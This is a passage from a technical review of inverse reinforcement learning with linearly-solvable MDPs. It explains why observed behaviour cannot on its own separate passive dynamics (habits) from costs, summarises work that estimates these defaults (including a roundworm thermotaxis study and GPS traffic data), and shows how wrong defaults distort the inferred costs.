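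Trajectory data have a disadvantage in long tasks. If a route requires 20 particular choices between two equally likely moves, a random baseline follows it about once in a million attempts, so a few thousand baseline trajectories may include none that resembles the demonstrator's. Uchibe's classifier, by contrast, can learn from each of the 20 choices separately.

Another way to avoid an explicit model is to replace averages under p with averages over recorded passive transitions. *Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics* (Nishi, James and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that learns desirabilities this way, without a model of the drift or the noise. It still requires knowledge of how commands affect the state. On recorded traffic data, the resulting controller merged onto a freeway successfully more than 90% of the time. But the algorithm uses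 known state costs to estimate the noise, and an observer of a human demonstrator does not know those costs.

All of these methods can use a person's own behaviour, such as idle wandering or everyday driving, as the baseline. The baseline then reflects whatever shaped that behaviour, including any purposes the person had at the time.

### Estimation from measured costs

Burdelis and Ikeda proposed in 2011 to estimate the passive dynamics by working backwards from the cost of each step, an idea Burdelis developed in a 2013 thesis. Todorov's method for building action costs into the passive dynamics requires all the costs and transition probabilities in advance, whereas Burdelis wanted an agent to discover the passive dynamics while exploring.

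Suppose n next states are reachable from x. The unknowns are n − 1 free passive probabilities and one state cost, since the last probability follows from the others. The agent follows n different known distributions u₁, ..., uₙ in that state and measures the total cost of each. Every measurement gives an equation

```
measured cost  =  q(x) + KL( uᵢ(·|x) || p(·|x) )
```

These equations are linear in q(x) and the logarithms of the passive probabilities, so the agent can solve them directly.

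For example, suppose that only left and right are possible. Going left with probability 2/3 has a measured cost of 1.017, and going right with probability 2/3 has a measured cost of 1.384. The two distributions have the same entropy, so their costs differ by 0.366 only because the second moves 1/3 of the probability from left to right. The difference is therefore one third of the log odds of left over right under the passive dynamics. This makes the odds 3 to 1, so the passive probabilities are 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right. The KL divergence of the first distribution from the passive one is then 0.017, and subtracting this from the measured cost of 1.017 leaves a state cost of 1.

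Burdelis tested the method on the grid with momentum and walls. Each test distribution made one adjacent square twice as likely as each of the others, and the method recovered the passive dynamics and state costs to within numerical precision. In a second version, the agent collected one equation at each visit to a state while also learning the desirabilities. By the end of the simulations, it had solved the equations for at least 99.3% of the states. It learned the cost-to-go almost as fast as an agent that knew p and q from the start. The agent's behaviour sometimes changed so little between visits that successive equations were nearly the same, so Burdelis collected two more equations per state than the theory requires. Kinjo and colleagues point out that the 2011 method does not apply to continuous problems.

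A person would have to follow several prescribed distributions in the same state, and the observer would have to measure the control cost of each in nats, which no instrument does. Response times might serve as a measure if Lai and Gershman's assumption about them is right, but the observer would still need to know how to convert seconds to nats.

Solving the equations also doesn't test whether the person has a KL control cost. With n independent measurements and n unknowns, any list of costs yields some valid set of passive probabilities. In the example, measured costs of 1 and 3 would also have a solution, with passive odds of about 400 to 1. A test could measure the costs of further distributions and compare them with the costs predicted by the passive dynamics inferred from the first n.

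### Fitting part of the default to the demonstrations

Dvijotham and Todorov's fit leaves the log passive probability of each recorded transition out of the likelihood, because that term does not depend on the costs. They suggest that future work could use the term to learn p from the demonstrations under additional assumptions. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), by Shoichiro Yamaguchi and colleagues, assumes the form of p and estimates its width from the demonstrations.

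Their demonstrators were *Caenorhabditis elegans*, roundworms about a millimetre long. Worms raised at a constant temperature with plenty of food later seek that temperature, but they avoid it if they have experienced it without food. The researchers raised worms at 20°C and placed 80 to 150 at a time on an agar plate that was warmer at one end than the other, with the middle at 17, 20 or 23°C. Software tracked individual worms for an hour.

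A worm does not know where it is on the plate, so the researchers defined its state by what it can sense: the temperature T and the rate r at which the temperature is changing. Without control, they assumed, a worm keeps going in roughly the same direction. Over a short interval Δt, the passive dynamics are

```
next T  =  T + r Δt + Gaussian noise
next r  =  r + Gaussian noise
```

The researchers chose the width of each noise term by nine-fold cross-validation. They divided the recordings into nine parts, inferred the cost-to-go from eight, and measured how well the result predicted the ninth. They repeated this for each part and chose the widths that predicted best on average. They used the same procedure to choose the strength of a smoothness penalty, which keeps the costs-to-go of neighbouring states similar. On artificial data with a known answer, the penalty reduced the squared error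 by 88.1%.

Fitting the widths this way is reasonable when the time steps are short, because control then shifts the average next state but hardly changes the spread around it. The spread of the recorded transitions is therefore a fair estimate of the passive spread. This reasoning does not extend to the centre of p, because moving the centre would change which behaviour counts as control. Yamaguchi and colleagues fixed the centre by assumption.

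They explain the assumption by inertia, saying that a moving worm cannot turn suddenly. But friction stops a crawling worm almost as soon as its muscles relax. Persistent motion is therefore closer to a habitual default than to how the worm would move without muscular effort, although the calculation is the same.

For well-fed worms, the inferred desirability was highest at 20°C with no change in temperature. Two patterns extended from this peak. In the first, which the researchers call directed migration, states were more desirable when the worm's temperature was moving toward 20°C, warming if below it and cooling if above it. This resembles an engineer's controller that responds to both the distance from a target and how fast that distance is changing. The second, isothermal migration, was a preference for a constant temperature, whatever that temperature was.

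Hunger and the loss of particular sensory neurons changed these patterns.

| Worms | Behaviour on the plate | Inferred strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | Gathered near 20°C | Directed and isothermal migration |
| Starved | Dispersed in the colder region and avoided the warm one | Avoided 20°C using temperature alone; kept isothermal migration |
| Without AFD neurons | Moved towards the cold | Colder was better, whatever the rate of change |
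| Without AWC neurons | Gathered near 20°C | Similar to fed worms |
| Without ASI neurons | Gathered near 20°C | Directed and isothermal migration |

In worms without AFD neurons, the inferred strategy no longer depended on the rate of temperature change. This fits earlier evidence that these neurons encode that rate. The method had no information about which neurons a worm lacked, so the agreement is an independent check.

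Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested whether the two patterns in fed worms could have arisen by chance. They made 1,000 surrogate datasets by shuffling the recorded temperatures while preserving their autocorrelation, then repeated the inference on each. Both patterns were stronger in the real data than in the surrogates (p < 0.001 for each). When the researchers simulated worms with the inferred strategy, starting at 15, 20 and 25°C, most gathered around 20°C.

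The surrogate test matters because the assumed default could lead an observer to interpret aimless turning as a preference for constant temperature, which is the isothermal pattern. A worm heading straight up the gradient is already warming as fast as its speed allows, so any turn will slow its warming, but the default predicts no such slowing on average. The surrogates should show much of the same effect because they have the same autocorrelation. The pattern is stronger in the real worms, which suggests that aimless turning does not fully explain it, though it could still account for part of the pattern's strength.

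The researchers did not compare persistent motion with any other passive dynamics, though they note that the mathematics does not require a Gaussian distribution and that they could have chosen another. They did compare the full model with one whose state contained only the temperature. The full model predicted held-out transitions better (p = 0.0002), so they conclude that fed worms use both temperature and its rate of change. However, a state without the rate of change cannot represent persistent motion, so the simpler model must also have had different passive dynamics. Some of the improvement may have come from predicting that worms keep moving in the same direction, which is not evidence of what they want.

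The model also failed to account for the worms' sharp turns. These occasionally interrupt long runs, and the inferred desirability was unrelated to how often they occurred. The researchers attribute this to having far more data points from runs than from turns. A default of persistent motion with Gaussian noise also makes abrupt reversals extremely improbable, so it is poorly suited to an animal that makes them regularly.

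Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that their approach would work for any organism and that passive dynamics make it especially suitable for natural movement. They add that none of the human behaviour studies they cite had considered passive dynamics.

### The procedures compared

The uniform, physical and partly fitted defaults need no recordings besides the demonstrations, but they rely most heavily on assumptions.

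| Procedure | What it needs besides the demonstrations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform probabilities | A list of possible moves from each state | Treats the effects of gravity, momentum and habit as preferences |
| Physical model | Equations of motion and the size of the noise | A relaxed body does not reveal the noise of active movement |
| Regression (Kinjo and colleagues) | Exploratory movements, the commands behind them and a value for σ | Anything missing from the fitted model counts as control |
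| Classifier (Uchibe) | Baseline transitions that cover the demonstrator's states | The inferred costs depend on what the baseline behaviour was for |
| Relative entropy (Boularias and colleagues) | Trajectories under a baseline policy | In long tasks, few baseline trajectories resemble the demonstrations |
| Measured costs (Burdelis) | The cost of each step under several known distributions | Nobody can measure a person's costs in nats |
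| Partial fitting (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | An assumed form for the passive dynamics | Fitting the widths does not test the assumed form |

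## Why behaviour alone cannot separate passive dynamics from costs

Without baseline data, an observer cannot estimate both the passive dynamics and the costs from demonstrations of a single task, however long the record, because the observer can always change the assumed passive dynamics and adjust the costs to compensate, leaving the predicted behaviour the same.

### The exchange

Take an LMDP with passive dynamics p, state costs q and desirabilities z. Choose any positive number h(y) for each state y, and use these numbers to tilt the passive dynamics:

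```
p'(y|x) = p(y|x) h(y) / N(x)
N(x)    = sum over y of p(y|x) h(y)
```

N(x) makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the desirabilities change to z' = z/h, the factor h cancels:

```
p'(y|x) z'(y) = p(y|x) z(y) / N(x)
```

N(x) is the same for every next state, so it does not affect the odds between them, and the optimal policy stays the same. The linear equation then gives the new state costs:

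```
q'(x) = log G'[z'](x) − log z'(x)
      = log G[z](x) − log N(x) − log z(x) + log h(x)
      = q(x) + log h(x) − log N(x)
```

Here G' is the average under p'. At a terminal state the desirability is exp(−q), so the terminal cost rises by log h. The two descriptions give every possible record the same probability, so more data from the same task will improve the estimate of the behaviour but will never favour one description over the other.

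Adding up costs along a path shows why this works. The sum of state costs and −log p along a path determines its probability. The exchange changes this sum by log h(x) − log h(y) for each step from x to y. Over a whole path to a terminal state, these changes cancel except for log h of the starting state, so all paths from the same start change by the same amount and keep their relative probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in entropy-regularised models, where the agent earns a bonus for randomness, potential shaping is the only change to the rewards that preserves optimal behaviour in a fixed environment, apart from changes to the rewards of events that never happen.

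The corridor from the first section shows how different the equivalent descriptions can be. Each row of the following table sets h to a power of the original desirability z. All four rows predict exactly the same behaviour, and the exit has zero cost in each.

| h | Default probability of stepping forward from cells 1, 2 and 3 | State costs of cells 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
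| √z | 0.63, 0.77, 0.79 | 0.38, 0.47, 0.49 |
| z | 0.75, 0.92, 0.93 | 0, 0, 0 |
| z² | 0.90, 0.99, 0.99 | −0.92, −1.22, −1.25 |

In the third row, the walker has no preferences and follows a default. In the fourth, the walker likes being in the corridor, but a strong habit of leaving outweighs that preference.

A different default p' can fit the same behaviour only if it is a tilted version of the original default p. If p' produces the policy π with desirabilities z', then p' is proportional to π/z'. Since π is proportional to p·z, p' must be p tilted by z/z'. The tilt has one adjustable number per state, whereas a default has a probability for every transition, so most wrong defaults in a densely connected network cannot fit the data perfectly. In the corridor, where each cell offers only two moves, every default with the right support fits perfectly.

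Dvijotham and Todorov require state costs to be non-negative, which excludes some choices of h in tasks that end. The new cost of x is non-negative only if N(x)/h(x) is at most exp(q(x)), which is 2 in the corridor. The fourth row of the table violates this condition. If h is z raised to a power between 0 and 1, all the new state costs are non-negative, but if the power is above 1 and some original state cost was positive, at least one new cost is negative. The requirement also excludes defaults that oppose the behaviour too strongly. If h falls by a factor of 4 from each cell to the next, the default steps back from cells 2 and 3 sixteen times in seventeen, and the cost of these cells would have to be −0.06.

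Requiring non-negative costs never excludes the third row, whose costs are zero. It also excludes nothing in endless tasks with a finite number of states, because the observer can add a large enough constant to every state cost to make them all non-negative without changing behaviour. This holds whether the agent minimises average or discounted cost.

### Two exits

Suppose a person does not mind which of two exits they use but takes the left one 80% of the time from habit. The true passive probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the true costs are equal. An observer who assumes a 50/50 default is multiplying the true passive probabilities by a factor h, equal to 1 for the left exit and 4 for the right, and then normalising. The observer will infer that the right exit costs log 4, or 1.39 nats, more than the left.

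*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that if the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the reward it implies is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

An experimenter cannot expose the error by adding known costs. The numbers h do not depend on the costs, so the true model and the observer's model still make the same predictions. For example, if the experimenter adds a cost of 1 nat to the left exit, both models predict that the person will use it 60% of the time.

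The two models make different predictions when the default changes. Suppose the person spends several months in a building where the right exit is more convenient, and the habit reverses to 20/80. The person is still indifferent between the exits, so the true model predicts they will take the left exit 20% of the time. The observer might measure the new habit correctly but keep the old inferred cost. The left exit then gets a weight of 0.2 and the right exit a weight of 0.8/4, also 0.2, so the observer predicts 50/50. This prediction is wrong because the inferred cost still compensates for an error in the old default that the observer has since corrected.

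Observers often infer costs to predict behaviour under new conditions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch, cites the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes. Rules fitted to past behaviour may therefore fail when a government wants to use them to predict the effects of a new policy. Inferred costs can remain valid after such a change, but only if the observer has separated them from everything that changed.

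### What baseline data reveal

The exchange also gives an exact result for observers who use baseline data as the default. Suppose the baseline comes from agents with the same passive dynamics p as the demonstrator, who minimise costs q_b of their own. Their optimal behaviour is p tilted by their desirability z_b, so h = z_b and N = G[z_b]. By the linear equation, log G[z_b] equals q_b + log z_b. The inferred cost is therefore

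```
q'(x) = q(x) + log z_b(x) − log G[z_b](x)
      = q(x) − q_b(x)
```

The same subtraction applies to terminal costs. It also works if the demonstrator and the baseline agents discount future costs at the same rate. If they minimise average costs instead, the result is correct up to an added constant.

For example, an observer might use ordinary drivers' behaviour as the baseline for a delivery driver. If a toll road costs ordinary drivers 2 nats and the delivery driver's employer pays the tolls, the delivery driver's true cost is 0. The observer will infer a cost of −2, as if the driver enjoyed toll roads. If the observer requires inferred costs to be non-negative, the observer will have to distort other costs to explain the same behaviour.

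The subtraction lets an observer compare costs without knowing p. A researcher could use a patient's behaviour before a treatment as the baseline for behaviour after it, and learn how the costs changed without learning what they were. This assumes that the treatment did not change the patient's habits and that one set of costs produced the baseline. If the baseline pools data from people with different goals, the result is only approximate, because pooled behaviour generally does not match optimal behaviour under any single set of costs and the same p.

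### Joint estimation from car data

*Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP* (2017), by Masahiro Kohjima, Tatsushi Matsubayashi and Hiroshi Sawada, examines the problem of inferring passive dynamics and costs together. In its example, an observer knows only a person's past movements around a city. The passive dynamics describe how someone equally interested in every place would move, but nobody can observe such a person.

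Kohjima and colleagues show that estimating passive dynamics and state costs together has no unique solution. In a small example, they change the passive probability of moving to one state and adjust that state's cost-to-go to compensate. They also prove that different pairs of passive dynamics and state costs can give the same optimal behaviour, using the pair in which all costs are zero and the passive dynamics equal the observed behaviour. This is consistent with Dvijotham and Todorov's uniqueness claim, which takes the passive dynamics as given. Kohjima and colleagues call the lack of a unique solution unacceptable because costs describe what the agent tries to minimise, while transition probabilities describe which movements are possible.

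One remedy is for the observer to study several people who share the same passive dynamics but have different costs, and to add priors that favour costs-to-go near zero and passive dynamics near uniform. The algorithm estimates the strength of both priors from the data.

Even if everyone shares the passive dynamics p, the observer can tilt p by h and adjust everyone's costs to match, and the model will fit the data equally well. This adjustment is the same for everyone, so the data determine how two people's state costs differ but not the part they have in common. Only the priors favour one of these equivalent descriptions over another. Suppose everybody in a city tends to go to the harbour. The priors penalise this tendency once per person if it is in the costs-to-go, but once for each place next to the harbour, however many people there are, if it is in the passive dynamics. So if the strengths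 of the priors are held fixed, adding more people who behave the same way will shift the harbour's attraction from the costs to the passive dynamics.

Kohjima and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with four cost functions, each with a cost of 0 at its own goal and 1 everywhere else. The estimates moved closer to the true costs-to-go and passive dynamics as the number of observed transitions per state rose from 5 to 10 to 20. This is encouraging, but the true passive dynamics were uniform, which the prior favours. Passive dynamics that strongly favoured certain moves, whatever the goal, would have been a harder test.

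They then used GPS records from a car navigation app in the Minato-Mirai-21 district of Yokohama. The training data covered five days between 13 April and 1 May 2015, and the test data came from 2 May. They turned the streets into a network and treated three periods of the day (10:00–12:59, 14:00–16:59 and 17:00–19:59) as three agents with a shared default. The method predicted the test day better than random choice, Dvijotham and Todorov's method with a uniform default, and the same method with a fixed, randomly chosen default. They report these scores only in a chart.

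The improvement suggests that a learned default describes traffic better than a uniform one. It does not show that the division between default and costs is right, because a different division can make identical predictions. The inferred cost-to-go was lower near attractive locations, which is plausible, but nobody knows the drivers' true costs.

Another response is to choose one description by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this approach. Because behaviour in one environment only partly determines the reward, it selects a particular least-squares solution and studies how accurately finite data can recover it. The convention makes results reproducible, but an observer still cannot tell whether a person goes left from habit or preference.

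### Restricting the possible defaults

An assumption about the form of p can make the answer unique if no default in the assumed family is a tilted version of another. If the default is a bell curve with variance s², tilting it by h(y) = exp(ky) moves its centre by ks² without changing its width. In the roundworm study described in the previous section, Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded these tilts by fixing the centre. If the assumed centre is wrong, the method still gives a unique answer, but it counts some of the worms' default movement as preference.

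Methods for ordinary MDPs use similar restrictions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) jointly estimate an agent's rewards, how the environment really responds to actions, and how the agent believes it responds. Each has a model with adjustable parameters, and the algorithm searches for the values that make the recorded states and actions most likely. An agent's choices depend partly on its beliefs, so they can provide information even about transitions the observer has never seen. In tests on a simulated MDP and a transfer task, the joint method needed less data and gave more accurate estimates. The paper's proofs concern the convergence of the calculations, which does not guarantee a unique answer.

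An observer who records actions and their results can learn the real dynamics directly, whatever the agent wants. An observer using an LMDP lacks this advantage because they see only the policy π, which already combines the passive dynamics and the costs.

*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) restricts the problem further. It infers an animal's rewards and its possibly mistaken beliefs about a foraging task from a small set of task parameters, and recovered both for simulated agents. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) reports the same success for tasks with continuous states and actions. In both studies, the simulated agents belonged to the family of agents assumed in the inference. For a person whose habits lie outside that family, the inference could still produce a unique but incorrect set of costs.

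### Tasks with known costs

Several tasks with the same default are not enough if all their costs are unknown, because one tilt works for all of them. A task with completely known costs does break the tie. Rearranging the LMDP's equations gives

```
exp(v(x)) = exp(q(x)) · sum over y of π(y|x) exp(v(y))
p(y|x)    ∝ π(y|x) exp(v(y))
```

The first equation is linear in exp(v). In a task that ends, an observer who knows q and π can solve it for the cost-to-go and use the second equation to find p. The observer can then use p to infer unknown costs in other tasks. In the corridor, solving the two equations recovers the original costs-to-go and hence the even odds.

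In an especially simple case, a session stops after a fixed number of steps and the person's final position has no consequences. An LMDP agent gains nothing from control on the last step, so it follows the passive dynamics exactly. Cao and colleagues prove a more general result for entropy-regularised models. If the final rewards are known and the other rewards do not change over time, behaviour before a deadline determines the other rewards up to a constant, provided the agent can reach every state and its actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits. For these results to apply to a human participant, the person would have to know that the session was ending and have no private reason to prefer one final position.

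*Where Do You Think You're Going?*, by Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, points out that one task with known rewards may not be enough to infer a person's beliefs about what their actions do. Many sets of beliefs can fit the person's choices equally well, including, in some cases, the belief that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and in some experiments they also assume that people expect only results that some action could really produce. They note that their method could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that the right beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

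In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players' inferred beliefs about the game's physics explained their actions better than the true physics did, and the researchers used these beliefs to help them steer. The study shows that when the task is known, a person's actions can reveal something hidden about them, although in this study it was mistaken beliefs rather than habits.

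### Changed environments

If the default and the costs respond differently to a change in the environment, the observer can measure both. Suppose the observer swaps what lies behind the two exits. A habit of turning left will stay with the left door, while a preference for what was behind it will move to the right door. Before the swap, the log odds of going left are the habit plus the preference, and after it they are the habit minus the preference. If the person goes left 80% of the time before and 60% after, the log odds are 1.39 and 0.41. The habit is half their sum, 0.90 nats, and the preference is half their difference, 0.49 nats.

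Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Two agents with the same rewards, acting in two environments, determine those rewards up to a constant if the environments differ enough. Their model has a uniform default over actions, but the theorem can also handle an unknown default p(a|x) if it is the same in both environments. A KL cost is an entropy bonus combined with a cost of −log p(a|x) for each action, so the observer can treat

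```
c(x,a) = q(x) − log p(a|x)
```

as a single unknown cost. Once the two environments determine c up to a constant, the observer can separate its parts. The default probabilities add up to one, so the sum of exp(−c(x,a)) over the actions is exp(−q(x)).

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test for whether two environments differ enough. They combine the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments into a matrix. With n states, the agents' behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. In 100 trials with random environments of 18 states, the rank was always the required 35. The rank was also high enough for two grids of 100 squares, one with random errors in 40% of moves and the other in 20%. Small errors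 in the transition probabilities can change the rank, so the observer has to know them well. Rolland and colleagues also give a safety margin for estimated probabilities.

Changing the environment does not always help. Rolland and colleagues show that no number of experts can fully determine the rewards if part of the state, such as the weather, develops independently of everything else. A person's choices may reveal whether rain makes them take the bus, but not how much they dislike rain itself. In a simulated investment problem with 400 states, where the independent part was random changes in productivity, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for a unique answer. The answer became unique when the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, existing capital and new investment.

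An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need the true costs. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits expert behaviour in the old environments will also give optimal behaviour in a new one if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid with random wind, observing four experts, each under a different wind pattern, was enough to predict behaviour under other patterns, although the inferred reward was still wrong. The two-exit prediction failed because watching the person after the habit was reversed would have revealed something more, namely that the inferred cost was wrong.

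### Several demonstrators

An observer can also separate costs from passive dynamics by comparing demonstrators who share both but differ in patience. If an agent discounts future costs by a factor α at each step, the exchange changes the state cost by log h(x)/α − log N(x). Two demonstrators with different values of α would then need different state costs, unless h is constant. Suppose the observer watches someone who doesn't discount and infers a cost difference of 1.39 nats between the exits. The observer would expect a person who discounts by half to go left 67% of the time, because the difference counts for only 0.69 nats. If both people go left 80% of the time, the cause is habit.

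Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for recovering the reward from two demonstrators in the same environment. In a deterministic world, the demonstrators' choices must link all the states through comparisons, as in the corridor. When they varied only the discount factor on their grid, they recovered the reward up to a constant. With people, the observer would have to know how patient each person is and have reason to believe that the people share the same costs and habits, but people who differ in patience may well differ in habits too.

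If each demonstrator has a different unknown default, adding more demonstrators does not help, because the observer can still explain each person's behaviour as that person's default and set all the costs to zero. The same is true of one person in many environments if the default can change freely from one to the next. The theorems about changed environments work because they limit how the agent's way of choosing can change.

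### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) removes this limit. It models a person as a reward function and a planner, which is any rule for turning rewards into behaviour. A planner can include habits, biases and mistakes. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, and watching the person in more environments does not help.

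They describe three degenerate explanations of a given policy. In the first, the reward is zero and the planner ignores rewards, always producing the observed behaviour. In the second, the person wants exactly what they do at each moment and pursues it perfectly. In the third, the person wants the opposite and always does the worst thing for themselves. The corridor table includes LMDP explanations similar to the first and third, with costs that are zero or negative. However, an LMDP agent would still respond to new costs, while a planner that ignores rewards would not.

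Armstrong and Mindermann argue that degenerate explanations are among the simplest that fit a person's behaviour, so the usual scientific preference for simpler explanations does not rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A program that describes the behaviour needs only a few more instructions to describe a degenerate planner and reward. A realistic account of human biases and values would be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward in that account adds little length, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from its opposite.

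Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and argue that it will not happen in reasonable languages. Their conclusion is also about an observer who allows any planner, whereas the LMDP allows only one kind, which limits the ambiguity to the choice of h.

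The observer still has to justify that choice. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone cannot supply. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions. The test with sated rats depends on the normative assumption that a full rat does not want more food.

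## How wrong passive dynamics distort the inferred costs

The observer of the two exits assumed a wrong default but still fit the behaviour perfectly, because changing the inferred costs compensated for the whole error. With most wrong defaults, no set of costs can reproduce the recorded behaviour exactly. The maximum-likelihood fit is then a compromise, and the inferred costs depend on how that fit distributes the errors.

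### What the fit matches

Dvijotham and Todorov find the cost-to-go v by minimising a convex function L(v) of the arrivals a(y) in each state and the departures b(x) from each state. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to every v(y) is zero, which gives

```
a(y) = sum over x of b(x) π_v(y|x)      for every state y
```

where π_v is the policy that the model predicts from v. The left side is the recorded number of arrivals in y and the right side is the predicted number. The fit therefore gets the total arrivals in every state right, whatever default the observer assumes. It need not get the origin of those arrivals right. With a wrong default, too many predicted arrivals from one predecessor can make up for too few from another.

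Suppose a person leaves from room A or room B, each of which has one door to the garden and one to the street. The person has no preference, but out of habit goes to the garden 80% of the time from A and 50% of the time from B. An observer records 100 departures from each room and assumes that the passive dynamics give each door a 50% chance in both rooms. The model must then predict the same probability of going to the garden from either room, and only 65% matches the recorded total of 130 arrivals there. The observer infers that the garden costs log(65/35), or 0.62 nats, less than the street. The inferred difference would have been 1.39 nats using data from room A alone and zero using data from room B alone.

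The result also depends on the share of observed departures that come from each room. With 300 departures from A and 100 from B, the predicted probability becomes 72.5% and the inferred difference 0.97 nats. With the correct passive dynamics, the mix of rooms would affect only the precision of the estimate.

For small errors, the inferred cost-to-go of a state is too low by roughly the average of log(true p/assumed p) over the recorded arrivals there, measured relative to the other moves available at each predecessor. Errors of opposite sign can therefore cancel. If the habit takes the person to the garden 80% of the time from A and 20% of the time from B, the observer with the even default correctly infers no preference, although the prediction for each room is wrong by 30 percentage points. If the observer then corrects the default for room A only, the cost estimate gets worse, because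 the fit now implies that the garden costs 0.69 nats more than the street.

The state costs come from v through q(x) = v(x) + log G[z](x), where G is an average under the assumed default. A wrong default therefore affects a state's inferred cost twice, through the transitions into the state and through the transitions out of it.

### The wrong noise level

In continuous movement, the size of the passive noise determines the price of control. Let x be the distance of a hand from a target, and let the passive dynamics be a bell curve with mean x and variance σ². If the cost-to-go is kx²/2, multiplying the bell curve by exp(−ky²/2) gives controlled steps with

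```
mean      x / (1 + kσ²)
variance  σ² / (1 + kσ²)
```

and the linear equation gives the state cost

```
q(x) = constant + (1/2) · k²σ² / (1 + kσ²) · x²
```

The constant does not matter in an endless task. With σ² = k = 1, the hand covers on average half the remaining distance at each step, and the variance of a step is 0.5. The curvature of the state cost (the coefficient of x²/2) is also 0.5.

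Now suppose the observer assumes σ² = 0.5. If the recorded steps start from widely spread positions, an error in the predicted mean lowers the likelihood far more than an error in the variance, so the fit gets the mean right, which requires kσ² = 1 as before. The inferred k is therefore 2 and the curvature of the state cost is 1, both twice the true values, so the person appears to mind every displacement twice as much as they do.

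This error is visible in the data. The fitted model predicts a variance of 0.25 around the mean, but the recorded variance is 0.5. An observer who trusts the rest of the model can correct the error by dividing the variance of a step by the fraction of the distance that remains. This gives σ², which here is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

The same mistake has a different effect when the starting positions are closer to the target. The fit matches the average squared position at the end of a step, which it can do by adjusting the mean, the variance or both. The table shows the results when the starting positions follow a bell curve centred on the target and the observer assumes σ² = 0.5.

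| Average squared starting distance | Inferred k (true value 1) | Inferred curvature of q (true value 0.5) | Predicted fraction of distance remaining (recorded 0.5) | Predicted variance (recorded 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The first row describes a person who hovers around the target, since their own movements keep the average squared distance at 2/3. The observer then underestimates the state cost by almost half. The same wrong noise level can therefore make a person seem too careful in one experiment and too careless in another. The researchers who studied roundworms reduced this risk by using cross-validation to choose the noise widths.

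### Transitions that the default excludes

If the demonstrator makes even one transition with zero passive probability, the likelihood of the whole record is zero under every set of costs. An observer who uses Dvijotham and Todorov's method may not notice, because their function L omits the log passive probabilities of the recorded transitions. Omitting them is harmless when the passive dynamics p are right, but here it removes the term that would have been infinite.

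Suppose the observer in the two-room example wrongly believes that the garden door in room B is locked. The person uses that door in 20 of 100 departures from room B, and leaves room A by its garden door in 50 of 100. The fit matches predicted arrivals to observed ones, so it has to account for all 70 arrivals in the garden, and the assumed default allows them only from room A. The predicted probability of going from room A to the garden therefore rises to 70%, and the observer infers that the garden's cost-to-go is 0.85 nats lower than the street's. If the person had used the garden door in room B 50 times, the model would have to send everyone in room A to the garden. The garden's inferred cost-to-go would then fall without limit, and the calculation would never converge.

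A common repair is to replace each zero with a small probability ε. Suppose the only recorded departures are from one room, where the person goes to the garden once in 100 times and the default gives the garden probability ε. The garden then appears cheaper than the street by

```
log((1 − ε)/ε) − log 99
```

which is 2.3 nats for ε = 0.001, 9.2 for one in a million and 16.1 for one in a billion. A rare visit has become a strong preference, and its strength depends on a number that the observer picked for convenience. If the garden has other, ordinary predecessors, they largely determine its cost-to-go and the choice of ε matters little. In that case the error appears in the full likelihood, which falls by about log(1/ε) nats for each excluded transition.

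A bell curve never assigns an action exactly zero probability, but a narrow one has almost the same effect. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found such narrow curves in policies that neural networks had learned from small numbers of demonstrations. In their forward-learning setting, a simulated robot earns rewards and incurs a KL cost for departing from a reference policy fitted to expert demonstrations in advance. The reference policy's network predicts a mean action and a variance for each state. In states unlike those in the demonstrations, where the network should be unsure, the variance collapsed towards zero.

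The variance of the reference policy had a large effect in a task where a simulated five-fingered hand had to open a door. The researchers had 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each, and they gave every reference policy the same mean action to isolate the effect of the variance. That mean action alone succeeded about 80% of the time. With variances from standard neural-network methods, the trained hand succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

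Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem. All the neural-network variances had a floor of about 0.01, and at that floor, shifting an action by one unit still adds 50 nats to the KL cost. Rudner and colleagues explain that the variance has to increase away from the demonstrations, where the mean is a poor guess, or the KL cost will pull the learner towards that mean. Replacing the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution reduced the problem but did not remove it.

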